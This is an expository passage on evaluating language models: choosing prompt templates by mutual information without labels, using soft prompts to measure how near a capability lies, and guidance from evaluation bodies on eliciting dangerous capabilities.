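An evaluator with few labelled questions can choose a template by looking only at the model's predictions. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, pick the template with the highest mutual information between inputs and answers. They estimate it as

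$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where *H* is the entropy, the measure of evenness that Lu and colleagues used to order examples. Their method rewarded only an even spread of answers over the whole set, whereas mutual information also requires a confident answer to each question.

Suppose that, with one template, a model assigns probability 0.9 to "positive" for half of the reviews and 0.9 to "negative" for the other half. Its average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693, and each single prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If another template makes the model assign 0.9 to "positive" for every review, both entropies are 0.325 and the mutual information is zero. If the first template gave probabilities of 0.55 instead of 0.9, the mutual information would be 0.005.

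Sorensen and colleagues tested 20 templates on each of eight datasets and used mutual information to choose one. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen template's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the templates' mean accuracy to the best, and on three datasets it was the best template. The method was less reliable for smaller models. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.70 for the largest GPT-3 and −0.50 for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

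This method chooses a template without using the right answers, so it can't favour one that happens to match them, and it mostly avoids the inflation described above. But it also can't detect systematic mistakes. A model that confidently calls every good review negative and every bad one positive has the same mutual information as one that gets them all right. The method also needs access to the answer probabilities.

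### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

A search over text can miss an ability that only an unusual prompt would reveal. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) instead optimises a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that the evaluator inserts among the vectors for the ordinary tokens. These vectors need not match any words. Gradient descent, the method used to train the model, adjusts them to reduce the model's error on a task while the model's weights stay fixed.

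Nordby proposes the number of vectors as a measure of how near a capability lies. If *L*(*n*) is the model's error with *n* optimised vectors and *T* is an acceptable error, the distance is

$$C = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}$$

If there is no natural threshold, one can look for the point where adding more vectors stops helping. The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters. The error is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

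| Vectors | Repeat one token | Repeat nine tokens | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.11 |
| 512 | – | – | 0.994 |

Repeating one token is very near, while repeating nine is further away. A model of 410 million parameters already reached 0.158 on one token with a single vector, so the ability seems to be nearer in larger models. As a check, Nordby optimised vectors for ordinary text prediction, which the model had already been trained to do. On text from the training set, the error with 64 vectors was 3.41, the same as with none.

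On chess, the error kept falling as the number of vectors grew to about 512, but even the best model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suspects that the models have little real chess ability and that the vectors combined unrelated parts of the network to imitate the look of the notation.

A failed soft prompt is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a failed text prompt is. Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt with the same number of vectors, so the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best text prompt of that length. This argument works only if the optimisation finds the best vectors, but Nordby stopped most runs before they had converged because computing power was limited.

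Success is harder to interpret, because the optimisation may have taught the model the task. Nordby avoids fine-tuning because changing the weights can add abilities the model didn't have. But Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that soft prompts can make a Transformer memorise a finite dataset, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't rule out teaching. Nordby measured the errors on data the optimisation hadn't used. This rules out simple memorisation, but the optimisation could still have taught the model the task's general patterns.

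Optimising more vectors increases the risk that the training adds an ability the model lacked. In the chess experiment, a small network generated each vector from the players' ratings. For the 70-million-parameter model, whose vectors have 512 numbers each, 1,024 such networks contain about 68 million parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. They trained on 28 million tokens of chess games. Success with one or four vectors is therefore much better evidence of an existing ability than success with hundreds. Optimising the same number of vectors for a network with random weights would show how much performance the vectors can produce on their own.

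### Guidance from evaluation bodies

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have the most reason to worry about a low score from a bad prompt. Capability elicitation, their term for drawing out better performance, includes better prompts, tools, several attempts per question and sometimes fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have.

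Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have issued joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on a draft the US government released in January, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance recommends scoring all models' answers in the same way but choosing prompts according to the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant to find out whether one prompt works better for a given model. But they may need to adapt the prompt to a model to find out what it can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. The guidance also warns that elicitation can overfit, and recommends recording each change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on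 the results.

The AI Security Institute's checklist includes a baseline, a pilot study, precautions against test data leaking into prompt development, and a report of failed attempts. Without that report, a reader can't tell whether researchers got a low score after one attempt or a hundred.

How much elicitation effort is enough depends on which users the evaluator has in mind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, matched to both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and its expected use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. The target is then the highest accuracy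 a particular group could plausibly reach, rather than the highest any prompt could produce, which nobody can measure. The DeepMind paper notes that further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much elicitation an evaluation needs.
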